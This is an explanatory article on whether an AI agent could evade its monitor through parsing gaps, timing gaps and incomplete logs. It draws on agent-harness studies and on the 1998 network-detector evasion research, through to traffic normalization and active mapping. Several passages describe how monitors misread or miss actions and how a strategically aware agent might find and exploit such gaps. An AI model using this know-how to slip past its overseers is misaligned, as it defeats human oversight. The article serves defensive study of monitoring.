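# Could a capable AI agent evade its monitor through parsing and timing gaps?

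## How a monitor learns what an AI agent did

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command shell, a browser or a network connection. A monitor is any system that observes the agent in order to flag, block or record what it does. Organisations use monitors because nobody can read every step of every agent as it happens. Most monitors are programmed to infer what a machine did or is about to do from a message, a line of command text or a log entry, rather than observing the action itself. The inference can be wrong or come too late, and some of the evidence may never arrive. Network security researchers described this problem in 1998, when they tested systems that looked for break-ins by reading network traffic. AI agents add a further worry, because a capable agent might notice such a gap and use it.

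### One file read, from model to disk

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a text file. A language model on its own only produces text, so a separate program, the harness, has to open the file. Joshi (2026) describes how this works in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, drawing on the experience of building one. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in it, and sends back the results, repeating this loop until the work is done.

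Here the model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (read a file) and supplies its argument (the file's path). The harness extracts both from the reply and checks whether its rules allow the call to run without the user's approval. If not, it asks the user to approve the call. Once allowed, the call goes to the endpoint, the program or machine that carries it out. For a file read, the endpoint is the operating system, whose core, the kernel, opens the file and returns its contents. The harness adds the contents to a running list of messages and sends the list to the model, which writes the summary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet, which takes one tool to fetch the forecast and another to write it down. As the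 loop runs, the harness usually records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs in a transcript.

A monitor can be placed at several points on this path, and the same event looks quite different from each. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes what controls at the gateway, in the harness and in the kernel each receive when an agent reads one harmless file, /data/r.txt. The table adds two more points, the traffic to and from the model and the stored log.

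| Where the monitor looks | What reaches it when the agent reads the file | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model traffic | The tool call in the model's reply; the file's contents in the next request | Any direct view of the tool at work |
| Harness | The tool's name, the path or command text, the turn in the conversation | What the tool does once it has started |
| Network gateway | The body and headers of the request, if the tool runs on a server behind the gateway | A read that stays on the local machine |
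| Kernel | A system call that opens /data/r.txt, with the process that made it and that process's parent | The tool call and conversation behind it |
| Stored log | Whatever the harness wrote down | Whatever the harness did not write down |

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, and nearly every effect on a machine goes through one. A monitor at the kernel can therefore observe more activity than a monitor anywhere else, but Toyoda and colleagues point out that it also gets the least information about what that activity means. It receives file paths and process numbers, mixed with the activity of programs unrelated to the agent. Some designs combine monitoring positions. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, links model traffic to system calls.

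A monitor's position also sets only an upper limit on what it can catch. When Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions past ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, eight took effect without a check because none of its installed hooks covered them. Such failures result from where the monitor is placed. The faults in the following cases are mostly less obvious, because the monitor is in a reasonable place and receives some information about the action, but still ends up with the wrong account of it.

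### Several programs read the same command

Many agents would read the file with a shell command, which involves more steps than a dedicated tool. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five steps between the model's tool call and its effect. The harness packs the command into a message. A wrapper, usually a few lines of script around the command, passes it to a shell. The shell splits the text into words and interprets the special characters. The operating system passes the words to the program, and the program parses them again.

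Each of those readers has its own rules for quotation marks, spaces and line breaks. A monitor that reads the command text at the start of the path must therefore predict what the program at the far end will receive. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how well the monitor models every reader in between, including which shell is installed and which version of it. Having a perfect copy of the text doesn't help, because the errors come from how the monitor interprets it.

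MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls the general fault an "interpretation conflict". Its *CWE-436* (2006) defines this as one product handling inputs or steps differently from another and then acting incorrectly based on its perception of the other's state. According to the entry, the fault occurs mainly in intermediaries such as proxies, firewalls and anti-virus software, which act on expected client or server behaviour. Below, "parsing gap" means a case in which the monitor and endpoint read the same input differently.

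Yang and colleagues measured how often such gaps arise in ordinary work, when nobody is trying to cause one. Their corpus held 47,828 shell calls that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, made on Windows for six developers at one company over 11 weeks. Running the recorded commands again would have been unsafe, so the researchers sent each one down its original path but replaced the program at the end with a stand-in that reported what it received and executed nothing. They then compared the command sent with the command received using the receiver's own parser, rather than comparing the text directly, because two different strings can mean the same thing to a shell.

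Of the 11,982 calls whose text was of a kind that the path might alter, 1,199 (10.0%) arrived as a different action. Some lost quotation marks, and others lost characters or were cut short. On Linux, harnesses that passed a command directly to the shell as an argument delivered it as written every time, including all 161,214 calls in one outside set of Codex sessions. The 10.0% rate therefore applies to particular ways of launching a command and would be a poor estimate for agents in general. The transcript recorded the call that the agent sent and the result that came back, but not what any hop received in between, so a reviewer reading an altered call would have seen the wrong command with no sign that it had changed.

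One remedy is to let a command run without an approval request only when the check can read it exactly. Joshi argues that approving and refusing commands require separate parsers, because a single parser cannot be both exact and broad. The strict parser approves a command only if it interprets every character as the shell will, while the looser one refuses anything possibly dangerous. The strict rule leads to more approval requests for unusual but harmless commands. Joshi also reports that their own harness does not yet meet this rule, which suggests the rule is hard to meet.

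### When the monitor looks

A monitor can read an action correctly but check it before or after the moment that matters. This is a timing gap. For example, a check may approve a file that another program replaces before the agent opens it, or a log may describe a process as finished while it is still running.

Joshi found, for example, that in one mode of the harness, a user who interrupted a 30-second command immediately received a result stating that the command had been aborted before completion. In all three runs, the command actually continued to the end and had its full effect. Anyone relying on that result while the command was still running would have thought the danger had passed.

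A monitor can review an agent's action before or after it happens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity just before each tool call and uses it to decide whether to allow, review or block the call. In a standard agent, a wrong call becomes visible only after execution, through logs or checks on the output. Reviewing a call beforehand can prevent harm, but the monitor has to predict the call's effect. If the effect was recorded, a later review can use it as evidence, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

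Whether a monitor can stop an action depends on how it connects to the path the action takes. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* distinguishes between inline and passive network sensors, and the same distinction applies to agent monitors. Traffic must pass through an inline monitor before taking effect, so the monitor can hold it back. A passive monitor receives a copy while the original travels on. Passive sensors are more common in networks. For an agent, the approval check in the harness is inline, while a second model that reads transcripts an hour later is passive.

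Monitors also crash, fall behind and lose their connection. A system is fail-open if activity continues when its monitor fails, and fail-closed if activity stops. A purely passive monitor is always fail-open because nothing waits for it. The builder of an inline monitor has to choose between the two. Joshi recommends a fail-closed rule for agents scheduled to run at night, when nobody is there to answer approval requests: the harness should immediately refuse any action that needs approval. The drawback is that an overnight job may stop halfway, and whoever set it up then has to redesign it to run without asking for approval.

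### What a log can establish

The stored log is often the only record left by the time anyone asks what an agent did. When events arrive faster than a logger can take them in, its builder can have it store the backlog and let memory grow, drop some events, or pause the source until the logger catches up. Joshi describes the same options for a display window that cannot keep up with a model's output. Best-effort logging drops events under load, which keeps the machine running at full speed but leaves gaps in the record, quite possibly at the busiest moments.

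Missing log entries are harder to detect than altered ones. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Many agents offer neither guarantee. Pirch and colleagues found that most keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Cryptographic signatures and hash chains, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, can fix the integrity problem, but they don't help when an event was never logged. Such omissions happen by accident, as *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed with an unmodified harness that left out some tool calls.

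*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent sends documents by email and keeps a signed, chained log. The log passes verification and lists three external emails for the period, but the firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own record, delivered four. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao concludes that the question is undecidable until another record shows who sent the email.

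Two histories of the same month could be identical except that in one of them the agent also did something forbidden that never reached its log. Because the log is the same in both, no method that uses only the log can tell them apart, even if the log's signatures are secure. No sound method can therefore certify from the log alone that the agent followed the rules. Zhao concludes that supporting such a claim requires evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, which could come from a record that the agent does not write.

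That outside record must also be complete. Pirch and colleagues built a kernel monitor for their experiments and found that, when attached to a single process, it could miss events from any other processes that process started. They had to add filters to follow these child processes, and more filters for containers, which a separate program launches on the agent's behalf.

### Three questions for each case

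The cases come from network detectors, coding agents, kernel logs and the incidents of 2026. They are easier to compare with the same questions in hand:

1. Did the monitor and the endpoint disagree, or did the monitor lose events?
2. Did the actor know of the gap and have reason to use it?
3. Could the actor learn whether it had worked?

"Actor" includes both AI agents and the human attackers in the early cases. The faults are all public. The accounts give each fault's class, frequency and fix, but omit the inputs or steps that would produce it.

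A gap can exist for years without anyone using it, so separate evidence is needed to show that an agent knows about the gap and has a motive to use it. An agent is strategically aware if it knows or suspects that it has a monitor and takes this into account when it acts. Such an agent might look for a gap. An agent that is only trying to finish a task has no reason to look for one, though a gap may still cause the monitor to miss something it does.

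An agent that tries to evade its monitor by guessing needs feedback to tell which guesses worked. It normally gets the tool's output, so it can often learn whether its action took effect, but it can't necessarily infer whether the monitor missed the action. An inline monitor reveals its verdict each time it refuses an action, and Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. A passive monitor gives an agent much less to learn from because it returns nothing until a person acts on an alert, though it is also less effective at prevention.

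An accidental fault shows only that a gap existed. The command changes that Yang and colleagues measured were common, but nothing suggests that the agents knew of the gap, and it worked against them. Among 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parse error, 306 had carried valid text that the path then altered, and each time the error message attributed the fault to the agent's own text. In the researchers' tests, models responded by rewriting commands that had been correct. Where the path had altered backslashes in a Bash command, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases.

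A 10% rate of changed calls does not mean a 10% chance of evasion. The agents' confusion is not reassuring either, because none of them was trying to evade a monitor. Evidence that an agent deliberately used a gap has to come from other sources, such as reasoning in the transcript that mentions the monitor, or behaviour that changes when the agent suspects it is being observed. A missing log entry is not enough, because Zhao's fourth email would look the same in the records whether the agent had hidden it or the logger had dropped a line.

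## The 1998 tests of four network intrusion detectors

By the late 1990s organisations could buy network intrusion detectors, which read network traffic and raised an alarm at signs of a break-in. Most were passive monitors that copied every packet, the small unit in which computers send data over a network, and searched the copies for text from known attacks. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998), of the security research company Secure Networks, argued that this design had two basic flaws, and tested four of the most popular products to show the consequences. Vern Paxson, who had designed a detector at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, described several of the same attacks at about the same time.

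A passive monitor on a shared network gets a copy of every packet, whatever its destination, and there is no obvious way to send a packet past it unseen. Both flaws arise later, when the detector has to work out from the copies what another machine did.

### Why a perfect copy is not enough

The effect of a packet depends on what the receiving machine does with it, which the detector can only predict. The packet may never reach the receiver, since the detector often sits at a different point on the network. It may arrive when the receiver is no longer in a state to accept it. The receiver's operating system may discard a kind of packet that another system would accept, or the receiver may have run out of memory and be dropping everything. In all these cases the detector has the same copy it would have if the packet had been accepted, so reading the copy more carefully can't show whether the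 receiver accepted the packet. Zhao's argument about agent logs has the same structure, because two different histories leave identical evidence.

Ptacek and Newsham call a problem "ambiguous" when the detector cannot reach an important conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. They list nine ambiguities and do not claim the list is complete. Six depend on the receiver's operating system, two on the network's layout and one on the receiver's configuration.

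Researchers are still working on one of the nine, overlapping data. Networks often split a message into pieces, and the receiver joins them using a position marked on each. Two pieces can have the same position but different contents, so the receiver has to choose which to keep. In 1998 Windows NT always kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems let newer data overwrite it in some positions. Solaris used different rules for fragments (pieces of a single packet) and segments (the numbered packets that make up a longer connection). A detector on a network with different operating systems therefore needs the right rule for each machine and each kind of piece.

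Even if the detector read every packet correctly, it would still have the second flaw. Like any passive monitor, it is fail-open, so if an attacker crashes it or uses up its memory, the machines behind it stay as reachable as before.

### Insertion, evasion and denial of service

The paper defines three classes of attack. In an insertion attack, the detector accepts a packet that the receiver rejects. In an evasion attack, the detector rejects a packet that the receiver accepts. A denial-of-service attack crashes the detector or exhausts its resources, so that it stops reading traffic.

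Suppose a detector searches for the word ATTACK, and a sender puts one letter in each packet:

| Attack | Letters sent | What the detector assembles | What the receiver assembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | A T X T A C K | ATXTACK | ATTACK |
| Evasion | A T T A C K | ATTCK | ATTACK |

The receiver ends up with the same word both times, and the detector finds no match. Real attackers rarely have such fine control over individual letters. More often they disrupt the detector's reassembly of a stream, so that it loses its position in the stream and misreads what follows.

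An insertion attack works when the detector accepts packets that the receiver rejects. Tightening the detector's rules to stop insertion may make it reject packets that the receiver accepts, which allows evasion. To prevent both attacks, the detector has to apply the receiver's own rules, which differ from machine to machine.

### How the tests worked

Every test used the same known attack, a web request that exploited a script called phf on some servers. The researchers chose it because all four products could detect it and it was easy to reproduce. They wrote 27 short scripts that each sent packets to a target machine in a different arrangement, then checked the detector's console for an alarm.

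The target was a real machine running FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, and served as the control. In almost all the tests, a program on it printed whatever text its network software delivered, so the researchers could compare the detector's verdict with what had arrived. A correct detector would have raised an alarm in 20 of the tests, where the target should have received the whole request, and no alarm in the other seven, where it should not have. Two of the 20 were baseline tests, which sent the request without tricks to confirm that the product was working. When a product missed an attack, the researchers restarted the product, repeated the test several times and ran the baseline again before they counted a failure.

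Ptacek and Newsham could not test all four products the same way. RealSecure and SessionWall-3 were ordinary detectors that they ran on their own network. NetRanger came only with its own expensive hardware, so they tested a customer's copy over the internet and had to leave out seven tests. NFR, still in beta, was a general monitoring engine on which a user could build a detector.

| Product | Baseline tests passed | Fragmentation tests passed | Insertion tests passed | Evasion test |
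|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 | Passed |
| NetRanger | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 2 | Failed |
| SessionWall-3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Failed |
| NFR | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 | Passed |

(The table leaves out the tests of how each product followed a connection, which also exposed faults in every product.)

All four products passed both baseline tests, but none detected the attack in any fragmentation test that the researchers ran on it, even when the fragments arrived complete and in order. NFR's failure was the oddest, because a separate check confirmed that it could join fragments, yet it could not find the attack text in a connection sent in fragments.

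The last two columns show the trade-off between leniency and strictness. RealSecure and NFR raised alarms over data that the target had discarded, the fault that makes insertion possible. Both detected the request in the evasion test, which put it in a place that the protocol allows but programs rarely use. SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four, correctly rejected the bad data but missed the request. One evasion test on four products can only illustrate the pattern, and Ptacek and Newsham warn against treating the number of passes as a score, since a single bug can make a product fail a whole group of tests.

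The paper's abstract describes all four products as vulnerable to each class of attack, which is more than the tests showed. None of the 27 tests measured overload, and the test network was otherwise idle, so the claim about denial of service is based on reasoning about how detectors work. SessionWall-3 also passed all three tests labelled as insertion, although other packets that the target ignored did make it lose track of a connection.

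RealSecure had a further problem with its replay screen, which showed an administrator the contents of a connection as it happened. The screen processed traffic separately from the detection engine. The engine made at least some checks on packets before using them, but the screen appeared to make none and displayed data in whatever order it arrived. An administrator who opened the replay to check an alarm could therefore see a garbled version of the connection that had caused it. The paper advises operators not to trust such a reconstruction, as distinct from a plain record of every packet. The same caution applies to anyone who reviews an AI agent's session through a tidied display.

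The testers looked for gaps where they already suspected them, and they could see both the target's output and the detector's console. An outside attacker could have learned only from the target's replies. Ptacek and Newsham saw no reason to believe that skilled attackers weren't already using these faults, but they describe no case of an attacker doing so.

### Why the detector falls behind first

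A detector has to imitate every machine on a network to follow what happens there. Each machine handles only its own connections, but the detector has to handle all of them, plus any traffic addressed to machines that don't exist, which otherwise only uses bandwidth. It has to keep a record of every open connection and store incomplete messages until the missing pieces arrive. An attacker can easily add to this work, for instance by starting many messages and finishing none.

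A detector that can't keep up with traffic loses some packets before it can examine them. On the Unix systems of the time, the kernel copied packets into a buffer, a fixed area of memory, and the detector read them from there. If packets arrived faster than the detector read them, the buffer filled and the kernel dropped the packets that didn't fit. Operating-system logs can lose events under load in a similar way.

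The machines at either end of a connection can recover from a loss because the sender resends any data that the receiver does not acknowledge. A passive detector has no practical way to get a second copy, and often it can't tell whether a packet is lost or late. After enough losses, it may lose its place in the connection and then misread the packets it does receive.

An attacker doesn't always need heavy traffic to cause this. *Evasion Techniques* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) describes an attack on Snort, a widely used open-source detector, that needed only 4 kilobits per second, far less than an ordinary home connection carries. The traffic forced Snort's rule-matching into its slowest case, in which it tried an enormous number of partial matches. The researchers who found the fault also found that Snort could avoid it by storing intermediate results instead of recomputing them. That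 removes one slow case, but a detector still has more to do than any single machine it covers, and its owner has to plan for the extra load.

### What better code can fix

Most of the faults in the 1998 products were ordinary bugs. For example, some detectors needed code to verify a packet's checksum, a number that reveals damage in transit, or to join fragments. Some of the faults were so basic that normal traffic would have triggered them, and Ptacek and Newsham concluded that the vendors had hardly tested their products. Outsiders could not easily test the products, because only NFR came with source code.

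Fourteen years later, Cheng and colleagues tested three newer products, Snort and two commercial ones, which could block attacks as well as report them. All three withstood 18 of 20 ways of rearranging packets. The other two worked against every product, and both relied on splitting data into small pieces. Because Snort is open source, the researchers could trace its failure. It had passed only 269 bytes of reassembled data to its detection rule, too few to contain everything the rule needed to match. Snort had all the pieces, so the failure came from how it joined them and not from any uncertainty about the receiver.

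Better code does not help when the traffic alone doesn't show which packets the receiver accepted. Ptacek and Newsham thought the detector needed a second source of information to establish this. Later researchers tried to supply it by learning each machine's behaviour in advance, or to remove the need for it by rewriting ambiguous traffic in transit. The 1998 paper offers only a partial substitute, an alarm whenever strange traffic appears. Such an alarm would usually be right, since connections made up entirely of overlapping pieces are almost certainly attacks, but the administrator couldn't tell from it which attack was under way.

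A second source can also go out of date, so somebody has to keep checking it. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, tested nine kinds of overlap on four families of operating system and compared the results with three current detectors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek. Snort and Suricata let an administrator specify which operating system each machine runs, and apply that system's rules for overlaps. Those rules come from studies published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they treat overlapping fragments. For fragments under IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, Snort differed from the operating systems in 11% of the combinations, Suricata in 22%, and Zeek, which applies a single rule to every machine, in 25%. For segments, where the systems' behaviour had barely changed, the rules were still useful, and Snort and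 Suricata each differed in only one of 36 combinations, compared with 11 for Zeek.

It also has to be detailed enough. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, tested 23 network implementations and found 15 different behaviours. Detectors work from rules about pairs of overlapping pieces. When three pieces overlapped, those rules were enough to predict the result in only 25 of the 61 cases examined.

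Another apparent remedy is to let the detector act on its findings. NetRanger could instruct a router to block an address that appeared to be attacking, and its maker advertised this as a major feature. But attackers can forge the source address of many kinds of packet. An attacker who forged the address of an essential service could make NetRanger block that service, which would do more damage than a false alarm. Ptacek and Newsham advised operators never to react automatically to attacks that are easy to forge, and to exempt important machines from blocking. None of the four products appeared to offer such an exemption.

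### How far the argument reaches beyond networks

An inline monitor can avoid one of the two flaws and still have the other. A web application firewall reads each request to a website and decides whether to pass it on, so it can stop what it recognises, but it can still misread the request. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) sent 373,670 generated requests through five such firewalls to applications built with six common web frameworks, varying only the structure around the attack text. The paper reports 1,207 bypasses across five products, although its list of results marks Amazon's firewall as not bypassed, which leaves four. The researchers also built a proxy that checks requests against the published standards and rewrites or refuses those that don't comply, and it stopped every bypass they had found.

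Parsing gaps also occur without a network between the two readers. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov describe malware scanners that mistook a file's type, or parsed its format differently from the operating system or application that would open it. A simple, well-known virus could get past them with its code unchanged. In *My ZIP isn't your ZIP*, You, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that different programs can read different contents from the same ZIP file. Their reports led to entries for the programming language Go, the office suite LibreOffice and the web framework Spring Boot in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

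Only part of the 1998 argument applies to these cases. A file scanner has the whole file, and no router can drop a piece on the way. The remaining problem is that two programs can interpret the same bytes differently. The defender can often remove it by finding out which program will open the file, or by refusing files that programs might read in more than one way. The 1998 detector had no comparable way to determine that a distant machine had just run out of memory.

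A check on a coding agent's shell commands is usually more like the file scanner. It tends to run on the same computer as the shell, so its builder can find out which shell is in use and how it parses commands. The argument from insufficient information applies again when a command's effect depends on something the check can't inspect, such as a file that may change before the command runs or someone else's server.

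## Traffic normalization and active mapping

The detectors of 1998 worked from a copy of the traffic, which often doesn't show what the receiving machine will do with it. Over the next seven years, researchers worked on four remedies. An inline device can rewrite ambiguous traffic so that only one reading remains. The detector can also use a profile, built beforehand, of how each machine resolves ambiguities, follow several readings at once, or get a report from the receiving machine. In *Preventing layer 3/4 evasions*, a post to a security mailing list, Paxson (2007) compared the four and leaned towards rewriting, but saw no consensus. Snort's developers had apparently chosen to use profiles of each machine instead.

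### Rewriting traffic so that it has one reading

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, called their inline device a traffic normalizer. It sits where an organisation's network meets the internet, and incoming packets pass through it before the detector gets its copy. The normalizer lets traffic in but removes features that different receivers might treat differently, whereas a firewall in the same place would decide which services outsiders may reach. Another group developed the same idea at about the same time and called it a protocol scrubber.

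A sender can transmit the same stretch of a connection twice with different contents, and receivers differ over which version they use. The normalizer keeps the first version and, if the second differs, overwrites the second with the first before passing it on. The detector and the receiver then get the same data, whichever version the receiver uses. To do this, the normalizer must store data until the receiver acknowledges it. *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization* (Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson, 2008) describes reliably detecting such mismatched copies as particularly challenging.

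Handley and colleagues looked for other ambiguities by going through each protocol's header field by field. A header is the block of control information at the front of a packet. For each field, they considered its possible values and their meanings, how an attacker might exploit them, how the normalizer could respond, and how that response would affect legitimate traffic. The table gives five of their results for version 4 of the internet protocol (IP).

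| Header field | Why the detector can't predict the outcome | What the normalizer does | Cost to legitimate traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved bit, which must be zero | Some machines may discard a packet that has it set | Sets it to zero | None |
| Fragment position | Machines resolve overlaps differently | Joins the fragments before forwarding them | None to the protocol, but joining uses memory |
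| Time to live, the number of further routers a packet may cross | The packet may expire before it reaches the receiver | Raises low values to cover the longest internal route | Breaks traceroute, a tool for diagnosing routes, and may let packets circulate forever |
| "Don't fragment" flag | A router may drop the packet as too large for an internal link | Clears the flag | Senders can no longer discover the best packet size |
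| Options | Machines may interpret them differently | Removes them | Some diagnostic tools stop working |

The researchers had the normalizer clear the reserved bit rather than discard packets that set it, even though such packets break the specification. If a future version of the protocol used the bit, connections would then continue without the new feature instead of failing. The researchers also normalized fields for which they knew of no attack, such as padding bytes that receivers ignore, in case they had overlooked one.

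The field-by-field review produced 73 normalizations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP (the protocol that most connections use to deliver data in order), nine for diagnostic messages and two for UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP. The researchers' program, norm, performed 54 of them. Checking every field makes it harder to miss an ambiguity, but it can't prove that none remain. Complete protection would have to cover every sequence of packets that the detector and a receiver might treat differently.

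### What rewriting costs

To measure speed, Handley and colleagues ran norm on 100,000 packets recorded from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's internet link. On a PC that cost less than $1,000 at the time, norm handled about 101,000 packets per second with every check switched on, compared with 727,270 when it only copied them. The test moved packets from one part of memory to another, so both figures leave out the time needed to receive packets from a network and send them out again. The researchers estimated from these results that a version built into the kernel could keep up with a link carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction.

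Norm made 112,308 changes to those 100,000 packets, mostly by raising the time to live or clearing flags. Since the recording was of ordinary traffic, nearly all the changes must have affected harmless packets. Handley and colleagues thought that engineers often underestimate the long-term value of leaving protocol behaviour intact, so they made most of the normalizations optional and let each site weigh the damage against the threat.

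Hostile traffic slowed norm considerably. The researchers split the recorded packets into about three million fragments and shuffled them. Norm took in 86 megabits of fragments per second with light shuffling and 41 with heavy shuffling, well under the capacity of their intended link. In a separate test, sending every TCP packet twice cut the rate to 60,220 packets per second.

An attacker can also try to fill the normalizer's memory with unfinished messages or fake connections. Norm caps the memory for fragments of unfinished messages and discards the oldest ones. It also monitors its memory use, and when the level suggests an attack, it opens new records only for connections in which a machine on the protected side has sent something. An outsider can't easily fake many of these connections.

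Unlike a passive detector, a normalizer can fail closed when overloaded. If its processor is overworked, it forwards traffic more slowly but still doesn't let ambiguous traffic through. However, an attacker can cut off an organisation's legitimate connections by forcing a fail-closed normalizer to discard its records of them.

### Restarting in the middle of a connection

A normalizer that restarts loses its record of every open connection, which Handley and colleagues call the cold-start problem. Operators have to restart monitors to recover leaked memory or load new settings, and an attacker can keep a connection open until that happens. An attacker who finds a suitable bug may also be able to force a restart.

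The earlier scrubber rejected any connection whose beginning it had missed, so restarting it ended all connections in progress. Accepting every unfamiliar connection would be just as bad, because an attacker could send packets for thousands of nonexistent connections and make the normalizer open a record for each.

Handley and colleagues use the protected machine's reply to determine whether an unknown connection is real. When a packet for such a connection arrives from outside, the normalizer removes the data and forwards the rest as a keep-alive, a message that prompts the receiver to confirm the connection's state. The normalizer stores nothing yet. If the connection is real, the receiver acknowledges the message, and the normalizer creates a record of the connection when that reply passes through. The outside sender gets no acknowledgement for the missing data and sends it again, so the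 user notices a delay at most.

The same method deals with resets, messages that end a TCP connection at once. A reset can get lost, and receivers differ in which resets they accept. If the normalizer deleted its record of a connection too early, the connection could continue with no record of it. The normalizer therefore sends a keep-alive after each reset and deletes the record only after the receiver confirms that the connection is closed. In both cases the normalizer gets a second source of information about the receiver, which the 1998 detectors lacked, though it relies on the receiver to follow the protocol.

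After a restart, the normalizer can't reliably recover the scaling factor for the amount of data each machine is ready to accept this way. Two machines may agree on this factor when they open a connection, but they never repeat it. Without it, the normalizer can't always tell whether a receiver will accept a packet. Its owner can ban scaling on all connections, which slows fast links over long distances, or save each connection's details somewhere that survives a restart.

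### Ambiguities that rewriting leaves

A normalizer can remove disagreements about which packets reach a machine and how the machine assembles them, if the machine handles clean traffic in the standard way. But it can't remove a disagreement that depends on the program receiving the data. For example, TCP lets a sender mark part of a message as urgent. If someone sends the word "robot" with the marker on the letter b, the program may receive "robot" or "root", depending on a setting that the normalizer can't inspect. Both readings are legitimate, so the normalizer has no error to correct.

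Akhavani and colleagues built a proxy that applies the same remedy at a higher layer, to web requests. A coding agent's harness can do something similar by running a command only under the interpretation that its check approved. Each of these tools covers only the formats its builder has accounted for.

A normalizer at the entrance to a network removes ambiguities from incoming traffic before the detector reads it, but outgoing traffic reaches the detector first. *Network Intrusion Detection* notes that a machine inside could therefore use ambiguities to evade the local detector while attacking a machine outside. An AI agent working inside an organisation would be in the same position. The paper suggests adding a second normalizer on the other side of the detector, or combining the normalizer and detector in one device. Neither would help much if the machines at both ends were working together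 to hide their traffic.

### Learning each machine's rules

Shankar and Paxson published the second repair, active mapping, in 2003. Their system profiles each machine on the protected network, recording the route to it and how it handles ambiguous IP and TCP traffic. When such traffic arrives, the detector looks up the receiver's profile and interprets the traffic as the receiver would. Active mapping doesn't alter the packets, so it doesn't break traceroute or slow connections. Most of the work happens in advance, so the detector does little extra work while it runs.

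More recent tests by Aubard and colleagues show how a prober can learn a machine's rules for handling overlapping data from outside. The researchers sent overlapping pieces of data, each with its own label, to a service that returns whatever it receives. The labels in the reply showed which pieces the machine had kept. A thorough profile takes many probes. The researchers needed 10,362 test cases for IP and 4,642 for TCP to cover every arrangement of up to three pieces in different surroundings.

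Profiles help, but it's hard to say how much. For fragments under IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, Aubard and colleagues found that Snort differed from the operating systems in 17% of combinations and Suricata in 25%, compared with 78% for Zeek, which has no profiles. The products with profiles also did better in their IPv4 and TCP tests. But the three products differ in many other ways, and the profiles dated from the 2000s, so the comparison doesn't show how much an accurate, current profile would help.

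A detector can also apply a good profile incorrectly. Snort and Suricata took their rules for the BSD family of operating systems from the same published description. When IPv4 fragments overlapped, Snort matched FreeBSD in all nine kinds of overlap, while Suricata differed in two. The Suricata fault received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Surrounding traffic can also change a machine's behaviour. Windows and Linux resolved six of the nine kinds of overlap differently when Aubard and colleagues tested each kind alone than when all nine appeared in a single sequence. Earlier researchers built their IPv4 profiles from the combined sequence, so a profile can be wrong for an overlap that arrives alone, even if the machine hasn't changed since the test.

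### When the machine changes

Active mapping assumes that a machine will behave as it did when the system last probed it. Paxson regarded outdated profiles as a significant difficulty because networks change often. Someone may update an operating system, or replace a computer and reuse its address. This creates a timing gap until the next round of probing, during which the detector applies the old rules and there is no sign that they are wrong.

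Routes also change. A detector could count the routers between itself and every machine to work out which packets would expire on the way. But Handley and colleagues point out that an attacker might be able to trigger a route change, which would make the count wrong until the detector measured it again.

Keeping these profiles current is even harder on large networks. Many assign addresses temporarily, so the same address may belong to a Windows laptop in the morning and a Linux machine in the afternoon. Others put many machines behind one shared address, which no single profile can describe correctly. *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017) describes Snort's table of individual machines as unmanageable under these conditions. In that study, Snort treated every destination as a Windows machine, and a tool that had once supplied such profiles automatically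 was no longer supported.

Aubard and colleagues suggest identifying operating systems automatically from their traffic and choosing a rule for each connection instead of each address. Attackers can use the same identification tools. An attacker who identifies a target's operating system and assumes that its owner has configured the detector as recommended can predict where the detector and the target will interpret traffic differently. This partly makes up for the lack of feedback from a passive monitor, but the prediction fails if the owner has used a different profile.

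A detector without profiles can raise an alarm whenever overlapping pieces disagree, and the 1998 paper predicted that these alarms would usually be right. Handley and colleagues were less confident, because real networks carry a fair amount of strange but harmless traffic, including repeated packets whose contents don't match. Aubard and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how often harmless traffic contains such conflicts, so the rate of false alarms remains uncertain. They advise that a detector that raises an alarm should not use the reassembled data, since it may differ from what the machine received.

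The simplest remedy would be for every operating system to resolve overlaps in the same way, so that detectors needed only one rule, but this is outside the detector owner's control. Aubard and colleagues recommend that developers agree on a rule. Even then, older machines would stay in use for years, and detector owners would need profiles in the meantime.

### Following several readings at once

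When the detector can't determine which reading is correct, it can sometimes analyse all of them. Handley and colleagues give the example of a login over Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a remote computer. Some computers erase a character when the user presses Backspace, and others when the user presses Delete. The detector can keep two versions of the typed text, one for each rule. However long the user types, one version will match what the computer received, assuming the computer doesn't change its rule partway through.

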